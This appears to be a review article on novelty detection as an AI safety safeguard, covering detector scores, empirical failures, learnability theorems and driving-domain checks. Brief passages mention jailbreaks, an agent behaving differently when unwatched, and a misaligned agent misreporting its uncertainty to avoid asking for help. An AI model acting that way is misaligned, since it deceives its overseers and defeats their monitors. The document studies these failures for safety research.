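# Limits of Novelty Detection as a Safety Mechanism for Advanced AI

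## The proposal to stop when an input is unfamiliar

Novelty detection is the task of telling whether an input resembles a machine-learning system's training data. Some AI safety researchers propose it as a safeguard, arguing that a system should act only in situations that resemble its training and should otherwise stop or ask for help. The proposal is attractive because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong when a machine acts in an open world, but developers do have the training data, and a program can compare each new input with it.

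*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), a research agenda Benjamin Plaut wrote at UC Berkeley, describes a robot that learns to make coffee on counters that hold only mugs and ingredients. The robot is then put to work in a real kitchen, where there is a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or neutral, and the training data fit all three possibilities equally well, because a robot that had learned any of them would have behaved identically in training.

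The robot's *training distribution* is the range of counters, mugs and ingredients it saw in training, and how often it saw each. An input is *out-of-distribution* if this distribution would never or almost never produce it, as with the vase. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use.

To apply the safeguard, the robot's makers build a second program, a *novelty detector*, from the same training data. For each new camera image x, it computes a score s(x), which is higher the less x resembles the training images. The makers also choose a threshold τ. While s(x) stays at or below τ, the robot carries on. When s(x) rises above τ, the detector flags the image and the robot *abstains*. It may decline to act, or switch to a *fallback policy*, a behaviour that its makers assume to be safe though not very useful, such as setting down the pot and standing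 still. It may also ask a *mentor*, a human or machine supervisor, what to do.

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless input, such as a striped mug when every training mug was plain, or it can miss a case it should catch. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its recall is the share of cases it should catch that it does flag. Lowering τ tends to raise both, so whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many needless stops to accept for each vase saved.

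### History

The idea predates the current concern with advanced AI. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel input as an important potential source of errors in trained networks, studied how the reliability of a network's output relates to the novelty of its input, and described a way to measure that novelty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed the same problem in machines that act. Its fictional cleaning robot moves from factory floors to an office, where it uses harsh chemicals or tries to wash somebody's pet with soap. The goal was a model that often performs well on a new distribution and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the phrase "out-of-distribution detection"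 to 2017 and lists novelty detection among the four problems closely related to it.

### The case for detection plus caution

Plaut reasons that a deployed system hopefully did nothing bad in training, since otherwise its makers should not have released it. If it does something bad after release, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment. He calls this misgeneralization, meaning that the system applies its learned behaviour in a situation where that behaviour is wrong.

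Plaut's examples come from several fields. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the same hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a self-driving car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk contributed to the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Plaut also counts jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a language model's refusals, as an adversarial kind of distribution shift, because refusal training protects only as far as it generalizes to such prompts. He also includes the agent that behaves well while people are watching and badly when they are not, since moving from supervised to unsupervised operation is a change of setting. This last example is the most contestable as support for a detector, because a change of setting can greatly affect what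 an agent does without making its inputs look unusual to a program that scores them.

Plaut lists several exceptions to this argument. A fault may have existed in training but gone unnoticed because it was rare or testing was inadequate, or developers may have noticed it and judged it acceptable. Several agents that are each safe alone may do harm together. He also says privacy problems seem largely unrelated to distribution shift. He presents the framework as a useful way of looking at AI safety, but explicitly not the only one.

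A rare fault can go unnoticed in testing and then appear in use even though the inputs haven't changed. If a fault strikes at random once in a million uses, a hundred thousand tests have only about a one in ten chance of revealing it, but a product used a million times a day will show it about once a day. The more thorough the testing was relative to the scale of use, the more strongly a failure in use suggests that something changed. For a coffee robot in a few hundred kitchens, that inference looks fairly strong.

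Plaut accepts that broader and more varied training helps. But he thinks it impossible to cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and the world keeps changing, so a system will eventually meet things that did not exist when it was trained. Amodei and colleagues also thought it important to detect situations that the training data had not covered, even though one of them had found that training a speech recognizer on many distributions helped it with new ones.

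One alternative is to rely on the system to generalize correctly, as systems sometimes do. Plaut uses the vase example to argue against this. The training data contain no information about whether the vase matters, so better learning from the same data cannot settle the question. Adding vases to the training set would fix only that case, and the next kitchen would have a different unfamiliar object on the counter. Plaut states that his argument assumes the robot has no additional information. A controller that had also learned from a large body of human writing would have plenty of evidence that people dislike having their vases broken. For such a system, the example would have to involve something that its wider training doesn't cover either, and it is harder to say how often that happens.

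The remaining alternative is constant supervision, with somebody checking each action before the robot takes it. As the number of deployed systems grows, there are too few people to do this, and people are often too slow even with one assigned to each machine. Another AI system could do the checking, but it may misgeneralize too.

Plaut therefore accepts distribution shift as inevitable and proposes that an agent call for help when it recognizes that it is out-of-distribution or uncertain, and act cautiously until help arrives. One person could then supervise many machines. Caution makes sense because an agent can often reduce its uncertainty before it does anything irreparable. The coffee robot, for example, loses little by waiting for an answer about the vase. But waiting doesn't reduce some kinds of uncertainty, such as that of a coin flip, and some risks are worth taking. In those cases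 he wants the supervisor to decide, even if the decision is to go ahead.

Three objections to this plan get a reply from him:

- *It is only scalable oversight under another name.* Scalable oversight is the effort to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Plaut replies that such methods typically leave it to the overseer to find the problem, whereas his agent has to raise it.
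- *Asking for help is impractical.* He concedes that there is some ratio of agents to supervisors at which it breaks down. His position is that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. Commercial pressure may lead firms to do so anyway, and for that reason he also studies caution without outside help.
- *The agent may not want to cooperate.* He grants that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. His method is part of training, with the aim of producing an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. He does not offer it as a monitor for catching bad behaviour after release.

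The reply about cooperation narrows the claim considerably, because an agent that raises its own alarm is a safeguard only if its training has already gone well. A separate detector that scores the inputs doesn't rely on the agent's honesty, but it works only if its scores identify the inputs on which the agent should stop.

Some early evidence supports having an AI system ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent with a mentor can learn to do well without making errors it cannot recover from. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that help improved the performance of a game-playing agent whose learned goal matched the intended one only in training.

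### Four premises

As an argument for safety, the scheme needs four things to be true.

1. The system behaves well on familiar inputs.
2. The detector flags every input that is unfamiliar in a way that matters.
3. What happens after a flag is safe.
4. Flags are rare enough for the system to stay useful.

The first three conditions together imply safety. An input that draws no flag is familiar in every respect that matters, so the system handles it well, and an input that draws a flag leads to a safe response. This holds however often flags occur. A robot that halts at every image is as safe as halting is, although it never completes its task. But the rarity of flags affects safety indirectly, because an owner who has to rescue the robot forty times a day will look for a way to disable the detector.

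In practice each premise holds only to a degree, and one can write the chance of harm on a given input as a sum:

P(harm) = P(harm and no flag) + P(harm and flag)

Good behaviour on familiar inputs and good detection keep the first term small, and a safe response keeps the second small. As an invented example, suppose the robot meets 100,000 situations, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. Without a detector, it causes an accident in half of the unfamiliar situations and in one in a thousand of the familiar ones, which makes 500 accidents plus 99. Now suppose a detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar situations and 5% of the familiar ones, that stopping is always harmless, and that within each group dangerous and harmless cases are equally likely to be flagged. About 50 accidents remain in the unfamiliar situations and 94 in the familiar ones, so even this imperfect detector cuts the total from 599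 to about 144. It also raises 5,850 flags, of which only about one in thirteen prevents an accident. Most of the remaining accidents happen in familiar situations, where a better detector would not help.

Stopping may be less safe than people usually assume. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping "may be anything but passive", for example when carrying a heavy box. A coffee robot that freezes while tilting a full pot has the same problem.

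### Novelty and danger

The scheme uses novelty as a stand-in for danger, but either can occur without the other. In the kitchen, a vase in the path of the arm is both new and dangerous. A striped mug is new but harmless, since the robot can fill it like any other. A familiar-looking input can also be dangerous. Suppose somebody has refilled the sugar jar with cleaning powder. The camera image matches thousands from training, so s(x) stays low and the robot stirs the powder into the cup.

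*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for cases like the jar by comparing inputs and correct answers together. With x for the input and y for the correct answer, a shift has occurred when

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

and this can be true although the inputs on their own are distributed exactly as before. A detector that looks only at x cannot register such a change. The same paper warns against the opposite inference as well: a difference between distributions does not by itself establish failure, and no general rule makes catastrophe more likely as some unspecified distance grows.

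An image classifier can make more errors on unfamiliar inputs and still get many of them right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that sorts small photographs into classes such as cat, truck and frog, using progressively brighter versions of the test images. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Yet it still recognized one of the cats at the most extreme setting, and it misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog. It is also unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected images at a brightness factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for every error it stopped.

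Guérin and colleagues then tested how much a perfect novelty detector would help. They knew which images they had designated as out-of-distribution, so they could simulate a detector that rejects exactly those images and count how many of the network's errors it caught. They ran the test on 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. The easiest sets showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, so every answer on them was wrong. Even there, the median recall (the share of the network's errors that the detector caught) was below 0.93. In at least half of these trials, then, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar objects.

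The 7% depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in that experiment, so it should not be generalized far. If a test set has 10,000 familiar images, with the 6.3% error rate above, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that the network always gets wrong, the perfect detector misses 630 of the 10,630 errors, or about 6%. With only 1,000 unfamiliar images, it misses 630 of 1,630, or 39%. The rarer unfamiliar inputs are in actual use, the larger the share of errors that come from familiar ones.

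One reply is to give novelty detection a smaller role. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, work on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They describe three complementary kinds of monitor, which check whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, whether an image resembles the training data, and whether the model itself is behaving abnormally. They also note that safety authorities, including the European Aviation Safety Agency, stress the need for the check against training data. A detector in this role has to catch the failures that occur on unfamiliar images, while other monitors cover the rest.

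Guérin and colleagues go further and recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, regardless of how novel the input is. This is easy for image classifiers, because labelled test sets show where the network goes wrong. Nobody has a labelled set of the situations in which a household robot would do irreparable damage, and collecting one by trial would mean causing that damage. Developers can measure novelty beforehand from data they already have, which is probably the best reason to keep using it even though it is only a loose guide to danger.

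## How detectors score novelty, and what no score can guarantee

Developers have to build the novelty score s(x) from the training data, and often from the trained system itself, usually without examples of the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet. Most methods belong to one of four families.

### Four families of score

The cheapest score uses the confidence of the classifier that the detector guards. For each label it can give, a classifier computes a raw number called a logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

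p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the highest of these probabilities as a sign of familiarity. Since a higher s(x) has to mean a less familiar input, the score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

Some later methods use the logits without converting them to probabilities. The energy score, for example, is −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which is high when all the logits are low. Still, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the original score remains highly competitive, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

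Other detectors measure distance inside the network. Just before its output, a network represents each input as a list of numbers e(x), its features. From the training data, developers compute the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average is then

s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

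Because of Σ⁻¹, a gap adds less to the score in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot. Suppose a network has only two features, which are independent and have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that lies 2 units from the nearest average scores 2²/4 = 1 if the gap is in the more variable feature, and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it is in the less variable one.

It is also possible to ignore the labels and model the data directly. Developers fit a model that assigns a probability density p(x) to every possible input, and use s(x) = −log p(x). For text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the usual score is the perplexity:

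s(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

Here n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the sentence's perplexity is 20. Dividing by n keeps long texts from scoring high merely because they are long. Conversations with language models pose a separate difficulty, because those models train on text about almost everything.

The remaining family compares several networks. Developers train an ensemble of them on the same data from different random starting points, and check whether they agree about x. Let H be the entropy of a prediction, which for two labels runs from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even split. Then

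H(average prediction) = average H of the single predictions + disagreement

and the disagreement serves as s(x). If one network gives 99% to "cat" and another gives 99% to "dog", their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits. That leaves 0.92 bits of disagreement. If both networks give 50% to each label, the average again has 1 bit of entropy, but the disagreement is zero.

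### An airplane and an ambiguous pet

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs, and somebody gives it a photograph of an airplane. Suppose too that the network recognizes dogs mainly by a long muzzle, and that the nose of the airplane happens to activate the same feature. The logits come out as 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is

exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(1)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.993

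so the novelty score is 0.007. The next photograph shows an ordinary pet, half hidden by a cushion, with logits of 1 and 1. Each label gets 50% and the score is 0.5. With τ = 0.3, the detector flags the pet and lets the airplane through.

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a τ low enough to flag the airplane would also flag the pet, along with every cat and dog about which the classifier is less than 99.3% sure. The energy score doesn't help either. It is −6.0 for the airplane and −1.7 for the pet, so the pet still looks more novel. A distance score also fails if the muzzle feature puts the airplane close to the average dog.

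The ensemble does better here. If every network gives the pet an even split, the networks agree, so the ensemble doesn't flag it. The ensemble does flag the airplane if some networks learned to recognize dogs by fur and others by the muzzle, because their predictions will differ. If they all rely on the muzzle, they will all make the same mistake and the ensemble will miss the airplane.

### Why uncertainty and distance are not novelty

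Li and colleagues think cases like the airplane reveal a flaw in the whole approach of detecting novelty with a classifier. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, and a distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and a network trained only to tell its own classes apart doesn't have to learn what separates them from everything else. They don't think a better scoring formula can fix this.

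Their evidence relies mostly on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In one experiment they trained a small network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Then they tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs, which the network had never seen. The AUROC was 0.537. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that tells a cat from a dog, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'.

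To see how much of the problem comes from missing features, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and trained a separate linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector can do. Even this "oracle" could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a more flexible oracle might find a boundary that a linear one cannot. But a real detector would have to find the same boundary without training on the unfamiliar images.

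Another part of the error comes from irrelevant features obscuring useful ones. When the researchers used both familiar and unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set worked poorly for others. For one of the networks, the 32 directions chosen to detect new object classes made the detector worse at picking out photographs of textures and wildlife.

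Confidence scores failed in both ways the cat-or-dog example suggests. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly unsure. Confidence scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also confidently wrong on some unfamiliar images, such as striped textures, where every confidence-based method did about as well as chance.

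Li and colleagues also set thresholds so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar images passed too. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar sets, the highest-probability score let through an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images. A score that ignored the image would let 95% through, so these scores do carry information about novelty, but far less than a safety case would need.

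The results for text were worse. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right on 96% of familiar test pairs. At the same kind of threshold, the confidence scores let through 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a data set built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from a set adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. The SNLI result is no better than guessing. But SNLI poses the same kind of problem as the training data, with the same possible answers, so BART may well be right about many of the pairs that passed. The detector therefore failed on SNLI if its job was to find new data, but perhaps not if its job was to prevent mistakes.

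### Attempts at repair

Adding the scores together might let each compensate for the other's mistakes. Li and colleagues summed a normalized confidence score and a normalized distance score. For some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on new object classes or wildlife. Both scores fail when an unfamiliar image's features match those of a familiar one, because the network computes its logits from the same features.

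Researchers can instead use outlier exposure, which trains the network to give every label the same probability on a collection of unfamiliar inputs, called outliers. In the experiment, this improved detection for most sets of new objects, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than 10%. A network trained to make uncertain predictions about odd inputs will also make them about blurry or noisy photographs that it used to classify correctly.

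Giving the classifier an extra label for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An extra label works if developers can roughly predict what the unfamiliar inputs will be, which they mostly can't for a self-driving car.

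Their objection to ensembles, and to other methods that measure uncertainty about the model, is more theoretical. This kind of uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data on cats and dogs it would vanish, even though an airplane would still be novel to the model. To show the effect, they fitted a simple probabilistic layer, which can represent its own uncertainty, on top of a trained network's features. Adding more training data made the detector worse. But I think the argument is strongest for models like this layer, in which enough data determine every parameter.

 

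Many weight settings of a large network can agree on all the training data and still disagree on other inputs, so an ensemble of such networks may keep some of its ability to detect novelty.

Scale helps more than the other repairs. The highest-probability score missed 83% of new object classes with ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet, and 56% with the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data. The oracle's error for the largest network was still above 5%, and the best real detector performed well below the oracle. Some of the most accurate networks also did well partly because their larger training set included the supposedly unfamiliar images.

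Density models seem to avoid the problem, because they describe the data and not the differences between classes. Li and colleagues object that a detector needs the odds that an input came from somewhere else, which depend on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a density model supplies only the denominator. Their simplest example has familiar inputs drawn from a bell curve of unit width centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones from the same curve centred at 2. The best density model of the familiar data is centred at 0, so its novelty score grows with distance from 0 in either direction. That wastes flags on low numbers, which are nearly all familiar, and yields an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left describes the data terribly, but its score simply rises from left to right, and the AUROC is about 0.92.

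The same thing happened with real images. The researchers deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features worse in small steps, and it got better at detecting new object classes at every step. They also tested a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates images, which failed badly on textures but did reasonably well on wildlife. In another of their examples, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks each breed's frequency can then rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, though both are ordinary.

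Some bad results come from the benchmark rather than the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that mistakenly included one of the classifier's own training classes among its unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.326, which is worse than guessing, and it rose to 0.911 once the class was in its proper place. The paper presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, since it concerns a mistake in one test and not a limit on detection. The example is a reason to check how a benchmark was built before concluding much from a single low score.

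### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

The ambiguous pet looked like a false alarm because it was an ordinary pet. But a classifier that splits its probability evenly between two labels will be wrong about half the time, and an owner might be glad of the flag. Guérin and colleagues build their case on this difference. For a network f, with Ω(x) as the correct answer for input x, they define the model's scope as

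D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects the rest. The task of approximating this monitor is called out-of-model-scope detection. The airplane is out of scope whatever the classifier answers, so a detector that accepts it fails by either standard.

They also argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. Even a new photograph from the same source as the training data usually lies outside the region that the training images span, meaning that no mixture of them reproduces it. Strictly, only the training images themselves are certainly in-distribution. Asking people to label images as unfamiliar doesn't settle the matter, because what is hard for a person may be easy for a network. It is usually much clearer whether an answer is wrong.

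Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector and also compared six real monitors. They tested the monitors with two networks and three image collections, using nine unfamiliar sets for each collection, which made 54 test conditions. Three of the nine sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images with small changes designed to cause errors. They compared every pair of monitors twice, once by how well they found unfamiliar images and once by how well they found the networks' wrong answers.

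The monitors ranked differently on catching wrong answers than on detecting novelty. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects whatever falls outside, caught the largest share of wrong answers but did not stand out on novelty detection. Clipping extreme feature values before computing a confidence score helped more clearly with catching errors than with detecting novelty. A developer who chose a monitor from a novelty leaderboard could therefore end up with one that is worse at catching errors.

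In their last experiment, they fitted the monitor without the training images that the network misclassified, which developers normally include. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class, which stretched the boxes. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places. The gain is small and they tested it on only one monitor, but the change takes almost no extra work.

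Their proposal changes how developers test a monitor but doesn't supply a new score, and Li and colleagues' objection to the existing scores still applies to inputs like the airplane. The proposal does make confidence scores look more sensible, because low confidence is a reasonable sign of error on familiar inputs even when it is a poor sign of novelty.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, adopts this definition and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs came from. Guérin and colleagues had not addressed how to choose the threshold and used the one that worked best in hindsight. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that switching to this definition requires no new test data, since researchers only need to relabel which inputs the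 monitor should reject. It adds that what counts as an error is less obvious when the output is a quantity. A system that locates a runway is always off by some amount, and somebody has to decide how much is too much.

Dario and colleagues deal with this by defining the scope as the inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate or safe. They also describe monitors that look for errors without measuring novelty, for example by checking whether a detected object has an implausible size or disappears from one frame to the next.

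*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses almost the same name for a different test, in which an input is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features its answer is known to depend on. If an image looked normal and produced a confident answer without activating those features, the monitor would discard the answer. This test is also a proxy for error, but the developer can check it while the system is running, when nobody knows the right answer.

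Finding one monitor that suits every purpose is also hard. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for tuning and comparing monitors, showed that a developer can tune a monitor to detect one kind of unfamiliar input very accurately, but that this affects its performance on other kinds.

### What "learnable" means

These experiments don't rule out a much better score, but learnability theory limits what any score can achieve. *GradPCA* (2025) shows that for any detector and any familiar distribution, there is some unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, a detector that accepts every unfamiliar input misses all of them, so it is wrong at least half the time. A detector that accepts nothing is wrong about every familiar input, which is also half the time.

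That result concerns a fixed detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider methods that could improve as they receive more data. A method A receives a sample S of n familiar inputs and returns a rule that accepts or flags. Let R be the rule's error rate on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that it meets in use. Detection is learnable, for a given collection of possible situations and a given set of rules, if some method satisfies

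E[ R(A(S)) − min_h R(h) ] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

in every situation in the collection. The minimum is over the rules h in the set, so the method doesn't have to be perfect. It has to approach the best available rule, and the same ε(n) has to work everywhere.

### Why overlap rules it out

Li and colleagues' two bell curves show why even a detector built with exact knowledge of both curves makes errors. Suppose that familiar inputs come from the curve centred at 0, unfamiliar inputs come from the curve centred at 2, and the two kinds are equally likely. The curves cross at 1, so the best rule flags everything above 1. It wrongly flags the 15.9% of familiar inputs above 1 and misses the 15.9% of unfamiliar inputs below it, so it is wrong 15.9% of the time.

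This error alone doesn't make detection unlearnable, because the definition only requires a method to match the best rule. But the best rule depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they make up 1% of inputs, the best cutoff is 1 + ln(99)/2 ≈ 3.3, and the rule catches only about a tenth of them. If they make up 99%, the best cutoff is about −1.3. The training data look the same in either case because they contain only familiar inputs. A method given the same data has to return the same rule, and no single cutoff is close to the best for every mixture.

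Fang and colleagues prove this in general. If the collection contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any set of rules worth considering. When there is only one familiar class and the share of unfamiliar inputs can take any value, a single overlapping pair of distributions makes detection unlearnable for neural networks and the usual scores. They suspect that detection is learnable in some special cases of overlap when there are several familiar classes.

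AUROC does not depend on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the best ranking of inputs still depends on where the unfamiliar curve lies. The best ranking runs from left to right if that curve is centred at 2 and from right to left if it is centred at −2, and which case applies cannot be determined from familiar data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a looser definition of learnability, in which the method knows the share of unfamiliar inputs in advance. Detection can then be learnable despite overlap. But "learnable" still means that the method's error approaches the best achievable error, which is 15.9% for the two bell curves.

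### Which assumptions restore it

Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar, and Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen the result by lifting the restrictions on which rules the method may use. If the training inputs are points on a line, for example, the gap between any two of them might hold familiar inputs that the sample missed, or it might hold unfamiliar ones. To be safe, the method has to flag the gaps, but then it also flags nearly every new familiar input. When a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every situation. This bound is 25% when α is one half.

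Garov and Chaudhuri then work out which added assumptions help. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where a developer can say in advance how much data will be enough, from *non-uniform* learnability, where some amount of data is enough in each situation but no single amount is enough in all of them.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | What the method accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs are at least a known distance g from all familiar ones | Everything within g of a training input | Non-uniformly learnable; uniformly if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
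| Either the familiar or the unfamiliar density is smooth, to a known degree | Small balls around training inputs, or areas where the estimated density is high | The same |
| The familiar region is convex (it contains every point between any two of its points) | Everything between the training inputs | Not learnable in general in two or more dimensions |
| The region is convex and the familiar data have an ordinary density | Everything between the training inputs | Non-uniformly learnable only |

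Convexity alone fails if, for example, nearly all familiar inputs lie on the rim of a disc. Connecting any finite number of them gives a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so almost every new familiar input falls outside the polygon. This cannot happen if the inputs have an ordinary probability density, because the rim has no area and therefore has zero probability.

Fang and colleagues find that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a large enough neural network can learn to detect novelty if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images, with 256 levels for each colour, has 7,399 digits. A guarantee that holds once there are enough data is therefore of little use for any data set that could exist.

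The known-distance assumption has a similar problem. The method accepts a ball of radius g around each training input. In ten dimensions, it takes billions of such balls to cover a cube whose sides are ten times g, and a small colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, so far fewer balls may be enough, but the theorem doesn't give developers a way to find out how many.

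### What the theorems do not show

The impossibility results show that no method works in every situation in a large collection. They don't show that the situations where a method fails are common, and they don't give the error rate of a particular detector in a particular hospital or kitchen. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and because the detectors face typical samples rather than the worst ones. Fang and colleagues rule out a single algorithm that works universally, but they conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both content and style. They regard the question as open for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

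The theorems also assume that the method never sees an unfamiliar input in training. Developers who can collect examples of what worries them are in a better position, as outlier exposure showed for new objects. The error rate in the theorems measures only whether the detector sorted inputs correctly, so missing a harmless striped mug counts as much as missing the vase. A detector with a high error rate might therefore still prevent most accidents, and one with a low error rate might miss the few inputs that matter.

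Average performance on realistic tests is a reasonable guide to a detector's reliability when unfamiliar inputs arise by chance, but when somebody is searching for inputs that the detector accepts, the relevant measure is its worst-case performance.

A developer who relies on a positive result that assumes a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has to know that distance beforehand. The developer cannot determine it from the training data, because it depends on inputs that nobody has collected yet. Testing the detector on several sets of unfamiliar inputs gives some evidence, but only about inputs similar to those tested.

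## What counts as familiar for a model trained on almost everything

Every novelty score needs a reference set of inputs that count as familiar. For a self-driving vehicle, part of that reference is written down as the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which the makers intend the vehicle to drive itself. Nobody has a comparable document for a general-purpose language model.

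### A written list of conditions

On 24 June 2026 a UN Economic Commission for Europe forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must describe each system's operational design domain (ODD). In the draft summarized in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this description covers where the vehicle may drive, road types and speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The rules are a harmonized standard rather than binding law for a group of countries that includes the US, China and Canada, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

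A monitor can check the list while the vehicle is moving. Take a truck whose ODD allows motorways, daylight and up to 4 millimetres of rain an hour (the figures are invented). The monitor estimates the current value v_c of each listed condition c and compares it with the set A_c of permitted values. The truck is inside its ODD if

v_c ∈ A_c for every listed condition c

If the rain reaches 6 millimetres an hour, the monitor registers that the truck has left its operational design domain, and the truck starts a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which should end in a safe stop. The safety argument for automated trucks in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) has the same steps, and its developers can also count how often the manoeuvre ends in a safe stop. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard ISO 34503 allows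 the system to hand over to a person who is ready to drive instead.

This kind of check has some advantages over a novelty score. Anyone can read the list and object to an entry, testers can drive the truck up to each limit, and every flag comes with a reason.

But the list of conditions can leave out one that matters. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which a vehicle may have no sensor to measure. It adopts a "permissive assumption", under which any condition missing from the list may take any value. Under that assumption, a truck could drive into the smoke of a grass fire while meeting every listed condition.

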